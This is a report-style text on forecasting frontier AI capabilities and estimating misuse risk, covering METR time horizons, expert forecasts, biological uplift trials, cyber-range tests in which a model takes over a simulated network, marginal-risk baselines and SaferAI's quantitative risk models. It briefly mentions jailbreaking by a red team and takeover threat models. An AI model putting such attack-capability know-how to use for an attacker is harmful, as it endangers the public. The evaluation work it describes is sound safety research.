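OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could complete at a given success rate had at least roughly doubled in seven months. They still failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks in October, even though METR had already put the best model's horizon at 16 hours or more.

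So Naam seems to be right about the level and about the slow improvement in reliable performance. But OpenAI's data don't suggest that progress on longer tasks has stalled. An assessor should express the threshold in the same terms as the measurement. If a developer sets a threshold using tidy test tasks and then checks it against messy office work, it will greatly overestimate how much time it has.

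Trends can also fail when the process behind them changes. If AI now helps to improve AI, forecasts based on past doubling times may be too slow. But Naam notes that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. If they are right, progress could slow again when spending growth does.

### Comparing a model with similar ones

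A developer can start forecasting a new model's risks by looking at comparable models instead of a chart. Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, staff identify a "reference class" of comparable models from Meta and other companies. They compare expected abilities, planned computing power, types of input, and release plans. They then test the models in the reference class and use the results to anticipate risks and decide which assessments the new model will need.

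During development, Meta checks the new model against what it expected based on similar models, and the results can trigger further tests. For example, once a model can code to a certain standard, Meta would typically test whether it could create cybersecurity risks. Similar models provide information about more abilities than a single trend does, including abilities nobody has quantified. Meta also looks at incidents involving comparable models when it assesses the risk that remains after safeguards. A company that knew about the Hugging Face breach, for instance, would have reason to check whether its own agents behaved the same way.

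The method works best when the new model is an ordinary improvement on the old ones. It fails when a new training method or new tools make the model unlike anything in the class. It also fails if the comparable models were poorly tested, because the developer then misses whatever the earlier testers missed. As with a base rate, staff should choose the class before they see any results and include the strongest model they know of.

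### Forecasts that were too slow

If there is no good trend and no close relative, a developer can ask people to forecast. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that would kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

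The median expert didn't expect AI to do that before 2030. But when the institute worked with the organisation behind the test, they found that OpenAI's o3 model, released in April 2025, already appeared to have done it. A planner who relied on the experts' dates would have used the 0.3% figure for years, although by the experts' own reasoning the higher figure already applied. Getting the date wrong mattered as much as getting the risk wrong. (The experts might also have been wrong about how much a good test score would help a real attacker, which is a separate question.)

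The institute had seen a similar result in a forecasting tournament it ran in 2022. The median forecaster with a strong record gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the median domain expert gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The institute later set up a standing panel of AI experts, and said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested the median panellist was still substantially underestimating progress.

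People who follow AI closely have also underestimated its progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra recalls predicting on 14 January 2026 that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be above 15. She had started with METR's long-run trend and raised her estimate a little because progress seemed to be speeding up. Within two months, METR had measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who had since joined METR, didn't take the number literally but thought her forecast was much too conservative.

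### Forecasts that were too fast

*AI 2027* is the best-known forecast that predicted faster progress than occurred. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario in April 2025. It described AI systems that take over AI research and become far more capable than people within a few years. When the group graded its predictions for 2025, it found that progress it could measure had been very roughly 65% as fast as predicted, although most of its descriptive predictions were on schedule. At that pace, a development expected in a year would take about 18 months.

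Predictions on the website Metaculus have moved later as well. In the spring of 2023, soon after the release of GPT-4, its users expected "weakly general" AI within about two or three years. In July 2026 their median date was August 2028, still about two years away. The question's wording may explain part of the delay. A single system has to meet several conditions, including passing a form of Turing test and learning the video game Montezuma's Revenge. Developers have little reason to build one system that meets them all, so the date could move later even if AI were improving as fast as people had expected.

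Shifting every forecast in one direction to correct for either record would be a mistake. Forecasters have often underestimated how quickly AI would improve on particular tests and overestimated how quickly it would gain general abilities or change how people work. But *AI 2027* also overestimated progress on some tests, so this rough pattern isn't reliable enough to turn into a formula.

Forecasters can also change their minds quickly. Kokotajlo had moved his dates later, but after METR's report on Anthropic he wrote that it seemed "the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all," meaning a period when AI improves itself very rapidly. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him and others who made similar changes, mostly in response to a report whose main evidence they couldn't see. When many experts revise their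 forecasts because of the same document, their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had reached the view separately.

### Leaving a margin below the threshold

A developer can avoid predicting a date by acting before a model reaches the threshold. In its first safety policy, published in 2023, Anthropic promised to test models at every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which combines computing power with improvements in how efficiently developers use it. It aimed for a safety buffer equal to a sixfold increase, which was larger than the gap between tests, so that a test should give a warning before a model became dangerous.

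The size of a margin still depends on a forecast of growth. With the invented threshold of 100 hours and the nine-month planning period, the developer has to start work on its safeguards when a model reaches 41 hours if the horizon doubles every seven months. The trigger drops to 21 hours if the horizon doubles every four months, and to 12 hours if it doubles every 89 days. A model measured at 16 hours would set off only the 12-hour trigger.

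Measurement error requires a bigger margin. If the true horizon could be 55 hours when the estimate is 16, the estimate may be too low by a factor of about 3.4. With a doubling time of four months, allowing for that error lowers the trigger from 21 hours to about 6. Models passed that level some time ago, so a developer using this margin would already be building the safeguards.

With a very wide margin, almost every new model triggers a warning, and staff may stop taking the warnings seriously. A narrow margin fails if a model's ability jumps past both the trigger and the threshold between tests. Margins are of little use for dangers such as harmful manipulation, which have no agreed numerical threshold. They work best for safeguards that need few resources to prepare early, because a false alarm then wastes little.

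### The EU's forecasting duty

The EU Code of Practice makes forecasting part of a developer's safety framework. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter define tiers of risk for their models. They must estimate when they reasonably foresee having a model that exceeds the highest tier their existing models have reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

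The Code also lets companies consider forecasts they produce with other developers. In March 2026, participants in the European Commission's taskforce of signatories considered combining the companies' estimates into an industry view, which they could update regularly and use in risk assessments, according to CADE Project's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*.

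Pooling forecasts could help, because each company knows about its own unreleased models but not its rivals'. A company also has some incentive to give a late date, since that lets it put off preparing, and a pooled forecast would show when its estimate was out of line. But averaging only cancels errors that differ between companies. If they all extend the same METR trend from the same uncertain starting value, the combined forecast will look more precise without being more accurate. It would be better to publish the spread of estimates along with the average, and to have each company record its estimate before seeing the others'.

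An industry forecast also can't replace a company's own, because the duty concerns that company's models. Competition can lead a company to reach a capability sooner than it otherwise would. At the taskforce's next meeting, in July, participants discussed clauses that let a developer consider advancing its models' capabilities because a competitor has deployed a potentially unsafe system. CADE Project's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that the EU's AI Office wanted companies to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances. A developer with such a clause should include an earlier date in its forecast range, in case a rival's release leads it to speed up.

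### Using a forecast with a wide range

Since forecasters have missed in both directions, an assessor should give a range and prepare for the part that falls within the planning period. In the METR example, the range after nine months is 21 to 464 hours. That is too wide to predict whether a model will cross 100 hours, but the developer can't rule it out.

The assessor should also name the observation that would narrow the range most. Here it would be a better measurement of the current model, using long tasks that METR had timed several people doing. If the model's horizon were 8.5 hours, the developer could wait for the next assessment even at the fastest of the three rates, but if it were 55 hours, the developer should start at once. For a company worried about AI speeding up its own research, records of how often agents finish real tasks, like OpenAI's, would be more useful. It helps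 to write down in advance which result would change the decision, because people can explain away almost any result afterwards.

A developer does better to treat claims about what happens after its planning period as research questions. Kokotajlo may be right about late 2027, but a developer with a nine-month planning period will reassess several times before then. Meanwhile, it can assign someone to study the claim and decide what evidence would justify planning for it sooner. A safeguard that takes two years to build is an exception, because its planning period already includes late 2027.

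Some alarming claims fall within the planning period. Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board speaking for himself, said in November that there was a "reasonable chance" of a world in which a disaster kills very large numbers of people within six months. Mother Jones calls the idea of a government overthrow that soon an outlier, even among people who fear AI takeover. An assessor can't dismiss such a claim as too distant, so it needs the same step-by-step testing as any other pathway.

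In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi argues that plans should work whether or not superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) arrives in 2027. He puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research arriving that year at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people now treat 2027 as the expected date. A developer could plan for both outcomes by starting the slowest safeguards early and delaying the quick ones until a measurement shows they are needed.

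## Measuring how much AI helps at the steps that matter

Even if we correctly forecast what a model will be able to do, we still don't know how much it would help an attacker. In the summer of 2025, researchers gave OpenAI's o3 and other leading models to people with almost no laboratory experience and asked them to complete the main stages of making a harmless virus. Shortly before, o3 had apparently matched top virologists on a troubleshooting test, but the people given the models were no more likely to finish than people who had only the internet.

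A high test score shows that a model can answer a well-posed question. To do harm with the model's help, a person also has to know what to ask, notice when the model is wrong, and carry out the work.

### Five kinds of evidence

Assessors have several ways to find out whether a model would help. The more realistic ones usually take longer and cover fewer models.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
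|---|---|---|
| Knowledge tests | Whether the model knows what a step requires | Whether a novice could get that knowledge out of it and use it |
| Expert probing | Whether a specialist can draw dangerous ideas or advice from the model | Whether a non-specialist could do the same, or find the advice elsewhere |
| Simulated tasks | Whether the model can complete a chain of steps in a copy of the real setting | Whether it would succeed when the setting is messier or someone fights back |
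| Controlled trials with people | How much better people do with the model than without it | What would happen with other people, other tasks or a newer model |
| Observed misuse | That real attackers use models, and for which steps | What they would have managed without one, and what nobody detected |

Observed misuse has no comparison group, so it doesn't show how much the AI helped. The intruder in the Mexican campaign used Claude to find equipment connected to a water utility's controls, but nobody knows whether the same person would have found it by hand a day later.

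The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) recommends combining several kinds of evidence, because one test is unlikely to settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. It suggests using expert probing to test whether a model can come up with ideas for biological threats, and trials with people to test whether it can help non-experts fix a failing procedure. It says nobody yet knows which combination is enough. Most companies' thresholds refer to "significant" or "meaningful" help, and the Forum acknowledges that developers have to judge for themselves what those words mean.

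### RAND's planning exercise

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an early controlled comparison that researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, ran in 2023. Twelve teams of three researchers played would-be attackers in four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two others also had a language model from the summer of 2023. The teams had seven weeks to write a plan for a biological attack. Eight specialists in biology and security then scored how workable each plan was on a scale from 1 to 9.

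Teams with a model averaged 3.30, compared with 3.52 for teams without one. If the models had made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 64% of the time. None of the 12 plans counted as satisfactory.

A team's make-up seemed to matter more than its access to AI. Mouton and colleagues added three teams with access to a model to one scenario. Two knew little about biology or language models and scored 2.12 and 1.25. The third was skilled at jailbreaking (getting around a model's safeguards) and scored 5.24, the highest of any team. But judging by its chat logs, its score seemed to come mostly from careful reading of published research. It also missed the group review, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

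RAND's result was quickly restated as a stronger claim. Walsh (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, quotes the conclusion that language models "do not increase the risk" of a biological attack by a non-state group. An exercise with twelve teams is too small to establish that. From the published scores, the 95% interval for the models' effect runs from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better, so the exercise could easily have missed an improvement of half a point. One of the two models also refused many detailed questions, which sent its teams back to the internet, so their results reflect the model's safeguards as much as its knowledge.

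### Novices in a real laboratory

The RAND teams only had to write a plan, but Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme seems to have failed mainly in the practical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on that kind of work.

The researchers recruited 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters companies use to block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks, participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged their samples didn't know who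 had used AI.

The main outcome was finishing the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models finished all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%).

The partial results were more favourable to AI. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 stages within the tasks, and model users had a higher success rate at 21 of them. In cell growing, 68.8% of model users succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that using a model made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned one. It suggests that models help modestly, but the true effect could be anything from a slight hindrance to more than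 doubling the chance of success.

The models were least useful for assembling DNA, where they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the weeks, the people using AI became less convinced that it was helping, while the people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

Researchers disagree about how much the need for practical skill protects against an attack. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that assessments relying on this protection may create a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. The trial partly supports their argument, since more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, a skill traditionally learned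 from a mentor. But very few people in either group completed the whole sequence, and the Norwegian case involved chemistry, which Danzig thought was easier to learn from written instructions than biology.

### What the trial could have missed

Before the trial, Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish. With about 75 people in each group, they would have had a 90% chance of detecting a difference that large. But far fewer people finished, which made the trial much less sensitive. The smallest rise it could reliably detect comes from this formula:

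p₂ − p₁ = (1.645 + 1.282) × √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n]

Here p₁ is the share who finish without a model, p₂ is the share who finish with one, and n is the number of people in each group. The 1.645 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 1.282 sets the chance of detecting a real effect at 90%. With p₁ at 6.6% and n at 75, p₂ comes to about 23%, so the models would have had to make success about three and a half times as likely for the trial to have a 90% chance of detecting the effect.

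Smaller effects would probably have gone undetected. Hong and colleagues calculate that if the models had doubled the share of people who finished, from 6.6% to 13.2%, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the difference. To detect it reliably, they would have needed roughly 350 people in each group.

The trial found no significant difference, but that doesn't rule out uplift. The 95% interval for the main outcome runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half. An effect too small for this trial to detect could still matter a great deal if many groups were attempting an attack. The trial does make it very unlikely that mid-2025 models could turn most novices into competent virologists within eight weeks.

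Even that conclusion applies only to those models. OpenAI released GPT-5 with about two weeks of the trial left, and by the time Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, developers had released several stronger models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Users may also have become better at getting help from AI, and the participants had only four hours of training in it. But the trial left out some obstacles a real attacker would face, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

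A trial that finds a model gives novices little help goes out of date faster than one that finds it helps a lot, because later models will probably help at least as much and could help more. An assessor who relies on a reassuring trial should therefore say which models it tested and check whether newer ones still fail in the same places. In this case, the assessor could start with a cheap test of whether a model gives correct DNA sequences.

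### Faster evidence from cyber ranges

Researchers can get evidence about hacking much sooner. They can give a model a target on a cyber range, a simulated computer network built for practising attacks, then reset the network and repeat the test with a newer model. They don't need to recruit anyone or wait eight weeks for cells to grow.

In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported results from a simulated company network that requires 32 steps to take over completely. Claude Mythos Preview took it over in 3 of 10 attempts and was the first model to do so. It completed an average of 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, but one complete run is enough to show that the model can link all the steps together.

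The range was easier than a well-defended network. Nobody was watching for intruders, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms that would have alerted a real security team. The institute said it therefore couldn't tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. The Frontier Model Forum notes that several companies' thresholds refer to well-protected targets, but that experts disagree on what counts as good protection. An undefended range may be fairly realistic for a small utility, because many American water systems fail basic security requirements.

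A range shows what a model can do by itself, whereas the laboratory trial measures uplift, which depends on what a person could do without the model. A model that completes all 32 steps might help a novice a great deal but an expert hacker only a little. To measure uplift, testers would have to put people of known skill on the same range, with and without the model. That would take longer than testing the model alone, but probably less time than a laboratory trial.

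### Marginal risk

Uplift is about one attacker. Marginal risk is about society, and it means the risk that one model adds to what already exists without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for assessing it:

1. Describe the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Establish how large the risk already is without the model.
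3. Establish what defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that the model adds to the risk despite those defences.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond to the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against this list and found that six were incomplete. Those studies might still have been right about the danger, but by themselves they didn't show that open-weight models had increased it.

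Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to fake sexual images of real people and judged the marginal risk to be considerable. Anyone skilled with photo-editing software could already make such images, but image models let people without that skill produce them in large numbers. An assessor comparing AI with an older tool therefore has to ask how many people could use the older tool and how much effort it took, as well as whether it could produce the same result.

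"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" judged that open-weight models added little marginal risk in automated searches for software flaws. It assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and it reported no known cases of attackers succeeding with open-weight models this way. That was reasonable in February 2024, but attackers have since used closed models in real intrusions, so an assessor would have to repeat the analysis.

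### Compared with what?

The size of the marginal risk depends on the baseline, and companies use different ones. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI's baseline is 2021, while Anthropic's threshold, as of May 2025, used the online resources of 2023. Amazon's baseline is the research and tools that are publicly available now.

The Forum sees a problem with each approach. If the baseline is today's tools, it rises as they improve, so a new model may seem to add little even as models' dangerous abilities grow. A baseline fixed at 2021 avoids this, but it may become less useful as the world changes. A 2021 baseline is also getting harder to test. To create a group without AI, Hong and colleagues had to block AI summaries in search engines as well as chatbots, and four of the 76 people in that group still reported occasionally using AI tools.

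*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six developers' frameworks also referred, explicitly or implicitly, to comparing themselves with rivals. OpenAI, for example, said it could relax its safeguards if a rival released an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm the facts and judge that the overall risk would not rise meaningfully. It would also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

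There is a sensible argument for comparing a model with existing tools. If criminals can already get the same help elsewhere, a safeguard may burden legitimate users without protecting anyone. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) similarly recommends judging open-weight releases against existing tools and closed models, with the most intensive testing for releases that go beyond the best closed models. It adds that a comparison at release isn't enough, because users can later modify an open-weight model in ways that weaken its protections.

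Williams and colleagues reply that the argument works only under conditions that often don't hold. Criminals would have to know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two models together. The argument is weaker still for accidents, because the harm grows with the number of people who use a poorly protected model. The company must also judge the abilities and safeguards of its rival's model from outside, although it has trouble measuring those of its own. Williams and colleagues point out that an aviation company could hardly persuade a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

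### How risk rises when the baseline moves

Suppose that ten models are released one after another, and each raises the yearly rate of severe attacks on utilities by 20% from its level just before the release. Every developer can say that its model made only a modest difference, but together the ten increases multiply the rate by 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2. The invented rate of 0.02 a year would rise to about 0.12, the same increase that AI as a whole causes in the utility case.

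A percentage increase doesn't show how much risk a model adds in absolute terms. In the example, the first model adds 0.004 attacks a year and the tenth adds about 0.021, which is slightly more than the entire risk before AI. The developer of each would report the same 20% increase. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating added risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

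*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that every model can look safe compared with the last while the total risk becomes unacceptable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that using existing models as the baseline could easily make overall risk grow exponentially, and it singles out developers who compare each open-weight release with their previous one. This growth isn't inevitable, since defenders may improve too, but a company that measures only the risk its own model adds won't find out whether the total is growing.

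Comparing a model with today's tools helps a company judge how much difference it would make by withholding or restricting that model. Comparing it with a fixed year shows how far the danger has grown since then, which matters more for deciding whether society needs stronger defences. A developer could report both. The tenth developer in the example would then have to disclose a sixfold rise since the fixed year alongside its own 20% increase, which would make it much harder to argue that nothing had changed.

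## Estimating the probability of the whole pathway

Once an assessor knows how much a model helps at each step of the pathway, they still need to estimate how often the whole pathway would run to its end, with the model and without it. In December 2025, SaferAI, a French nonprofit that works on AI risk management, published a six-step procedure for doing this in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025).

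### From a scenario to a total

The first step is to choose scenarios, which Murray and colleagues classify by attacker, target and method. Their lists for cyberattacks give 560 combinations, far too many to study, so they drop the unrealistic ones and favour attacks that have been common or that AI seems likely to change.

Analysts then break each scenario into quantities they can estimate: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. They also split each attempt into stages and estimate the chance of success at each. Narrow stages are easier to think about and to match with a test of the AI model. But a specialist estimating a broad stage, such as getting into a network, can draw on knowledge of how often attackers manage it by any route, while splitting that stage into specific routes leaves out any that nobody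 listed.

The third step is to estimate every quantity for a world without AI, using past frequencies, incident reports and case studies. A specialist then reviews the estimates. To test whether a reviewer would notice errors, Murray and colleagues sent one specialist twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with their supporting reasons. He objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one reviewer in a field with plenty of data.

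Next, researchers choose measurements that indicate how much a model might help. They use benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks, because anyone can run one cheaply on each new model. A useful benchmark must also include tasks that the best models still fail.

The fifth step connects the benchmark to the pathway. Experts suppose that a particular task is the hardest one a model can do reliably, then estimate the chance that a criminal group using that model would get through a given stage of the attack. Repeating this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty gives a curve from benchmark score to probability. When a new model comes out, the assessor can test it and read the new estimate off the curve without consulting the experts again. This step depends on judgment more than the others do, because nobody has data on how solving a hacking puzzle translates into success against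 a real company.

Finally, a Monte Carlo simulation combines the estimates. Each estimate is a range, so a computer draws a value from every range, calculates the yearly harm, and repeats this many times. An assessor can use the resulting spread of possible totals to make a claim such as "a 10% chance of more than $1 billion in damage a year", which is much closer to what a decision-maker needs than a benchmark score.

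### Nine models and nine experts

A companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applied the procedure to nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by a major state. Two of the nine involve sabotage of critical infrastructure, one at a small facility and one at a large facility.

Of the 43 cybersecurity experts invited to estimate AI's effect, nine accepted. They worked on only one model, of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. Even for that, each expert had to give about 50 estimates per round, with a range and a reason for each, and the process takes weeks or months.

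For the other eight models, Murray and colleagues used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in place of the experts. They gave it five invented professional profiles, such as a specialist in simulated attacks, and asked it to make estimates from each point of view. One human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

The experts and the language model both estimated values for the ransomware model, so their answers can be compared. The language model's estimates of the chance of success at each stage were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. These gaps compounded, so the experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times the language model's. The language model's five profiles also disagreed with each other less than the experts did. This might reflect real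 agreement, or it might only be because the same system produced all five sets of answers.

The people made mistakes too. One expert estimated that a quantity would be a third as large with AI as without it, apparently because they overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the AI of autumn 2025 than without it. In all nine, the estimate was higher with a hypothetical AI that could do all the benchmark tasks than with the 2025 AI. In some scenarios AI raised the risk mainly by increasing the number of attackers, and in others mainly by increasing the chance of success or the damage. AI did not consistently favour novices over skilled groups.

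The two exceptions were espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, where the estimated risk fell. The language model's reasoning was that current AI tools might slow or mislead skilled attackers. But at least part of the apparent fall came from the method, because the model's ranges were narrower than the baseline ones, which removed some of the very high values and lowered the average.

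Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Their estimates may be too high because they assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI and that defenders don't improve their own methods in response. They also leave out entirely new kinds of attack and handle rare, extreme losses poorly, which could make the total too low. The estimates for "current" AI are out of date. The best score they used on one of their benchmarks was 12.5%, and within about six months a model had taken over a simulated company network from start to finish.

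The exercise is useful because it makes disagreement specific. A critic who thinks the ransomware estimate is too high can say which of the ten inputs is wrong.

### Numbers for the utility attack

The same arithmetic applies to the hypothetical attack on a regional utility. All the figures in the table are invented. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, which avoids the simplest error, multiplying the probabilities as if the steps were independent.

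| Input | Without AI | With AI | Range with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 20 | 40 | 20 to 80 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 to 0.45 |
| Chance of reaching the control systems | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.4 |
| Chance of keeping the service down long enough | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.25 |
| Severe attacks a year | 0.02 | 0.12 | about 0.02 to 0.8 |

Without AI, 20 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 gives 0.02 severe attacks a year, which matches the 2% baseline. With AI, 40 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.05 gives 0.12. If attacks occur independently, that is about an 11% chance of at least one in a year.

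The assessor can find out where the sixfold increase comes from by undoing one change at a time. The rate would fall to 0.06 if either the number of attempts went back to 20 or the model stopped helping criminals reach the control systems. It would fall only to 0.08 if the model stopped helping them get into the network. So the extra attempts and the help with control systems matter equally, and more than the help with the first intrusion.

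The answer changes if we ask which input makes the estimate most uncertain. The last column of the table gives a range for each input that the assessor is 90% sure contains the true value. Multiplying all the low ends gives 0.004 attacks a year, and multiplying all the high ends gives 3.6, but the inputs are very unlikely to all be at the same extreme. If the inputs vary independently and each is as likely to be too low by a given factor as too high by it, the 90% range for the final estimate is about 0.02 to 0.8 attacks a year.

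Most of that spread comes from uncertainty about the chance of keeping the service down. If the assessor could establish that this chance was exactly 0.05, the range would shrink to between 0.04 and 0.35. Learning the exact number of attempts would hardly narrow the range. The developer should therefore next investigate how long utilities and hospitals can cope, even though AI doesn't affect that step.

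AI may have raised the risk even though the low end of the range with AI is the same as the single estimate without it. The chance of keeping the service down is equally uncertain with and without AI, so it cancels when the assessor divides one rate by the other. An assessor could therefore be fairly confident that AI had raised the risk several times over and still not know whether the risk was large.

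### When the inputs depend on each other

The calculation treats the inputs as independent, but some of them share causes. Suppose that half the groups are skilled, with a 0.5 chance of getting in and a 0.3 chance of then reaching the control systems. The other half are unskilled, with a 0.1 chance at each step. The average chances are 0.3 and 0.2, as in the table, and multiplying them gives 0.06. But the skilled groups have a 0.15 chance of getting through both steps and the unskilled ones a 0.01 chance, which averages 0.08. An assessor who multiplied the averages would estimate the yearly rate at 0.12 instead of 0.16.

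A Bayesian network is a diagram of such connections that can be used to calculate probabilities. Each event or quantity is a point with arrows from its causes and a table of its probabilities for every combination of those causes. Here, an arrow would run from the group's skill to each of the two steps. When the assessor enters new evidence, such as an intrusion by a group known to be unskilled, the network recalculates the other probabilities.

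The network can also include alternative routes to the same harm. In the utility case, staff might shut down the service themselves after an intrusion, as Colonial Pipeline's did. If such shutdowns caused a severe outage after 0.2% of intrusions, the yearly rate would rise from 0.12 to about 0.14. Analysts sometimes add a "leak", the chance that the harm occurs by a route missing from the diagram. Murray and colleagues set theirs to zero for simplicity, so their totals cover only the routes they drew.

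They also leave out the effect of success on the number of attempts, which could matter a great deal. If attacks succeed more often, crime becomes more profitable and more groups will try it. In the invented case, if this raised the number of attempts from 40 to 60 a year, the rate would be 0.18.

Each arrow added to make the diagram more realistic also adds to the estimation work. Jackson and colleagues point out that five inputs have ten possible pairwise connections and ten inputs have 45, and someone has to estimate the ones that matter. The probability tables grow even faster, since an event with ten yes-or-no causes needs up to 1,024 probabilities. Few experts would answer that many questions carefully. Standard networks also can't contain loops, so they are a poor fit for a contest in which attackers and defenders keep responding to each other. With evidence this thin, it seems better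 to include the one or two shared causes that could change the decision and say which others were left out.

### Asking experts well

Most of these inputs have to come from people, and how an assessor asks the question can change the answer. Expert elicitation is a structured way to get probability estimates from specialists. SaferAI uses a version of the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates, learn what the others think, and estimate again.

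Good elicitation starts with a question that is as specific as the steps of the pathway and specifies details such as which model the attackers have and how long an outage has to last.

Before the real questions, experts answer calibration questions, whose answers the organiser already knows. If an expert gives 90% ranges, about nine in ten should contain the right answer. If only half do, the ranges are too narrow, and the expert can practise making them wider. Some methods also give more weight to experts who did well on these questions.

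The experts then make their first estimates privately, so that nobody follows the most senior person. For each quantity, they give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and how confident they are that the true value lies within that range. Letting people state their own confidence helps to reduce overconfidence. Next they see one another's figures and reasons and discuss the differences, while a facilitator asks for the reasoning behind unusual answers. They then revise their estimates, again in private. The discussion is meant to correct misunderstandings and share evidence, and an expert who still disagrees should leave the estimate unchanged.

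Even then, people differ in how they treat disagreement. In the ransomware study, Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their answers were far from the group's average, as one might expect if they knew their peers disagreed. The correlation ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, so some experts were about as confident when they disagreed with the group as when they agreed with it.

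The assessor still has to combine the experts' final estimates. Suppose three experts put the chance of keeping the utility's service down at 0.01, 0.05 and 0.25. The middle estimate gives 0.12 severe attacks a year. The average is about 0.10, which gives 0.25, roughly twice as many. If each expert is equally likely to be right, the average is the better guide to the expected number of attacks. But it depends heavily on the highest estimate, so the assessor should report all three and find out why that one is so high.

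In 2026, researchers at MIT ran a Delphi study with 272 experts, about 30 times as many as SaferAI had. Who took part matters when interpreting its figures, because people who already worry about AI may be more willing to spend hours answering questions about it. The definition of "catastrophic" matters just as much. California's law sets a far lower threshold than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, so a probability that would be alarming under OpenAI's definition may be unremarkable under California's.

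### When the calculation may be wrong

All these ranges assume that the calculation is sound. In 1954, American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would add almost nothing to the explosion. More precise measurements of the other ingredients would not have corrected that error.

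Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula that allows for this kind of error:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

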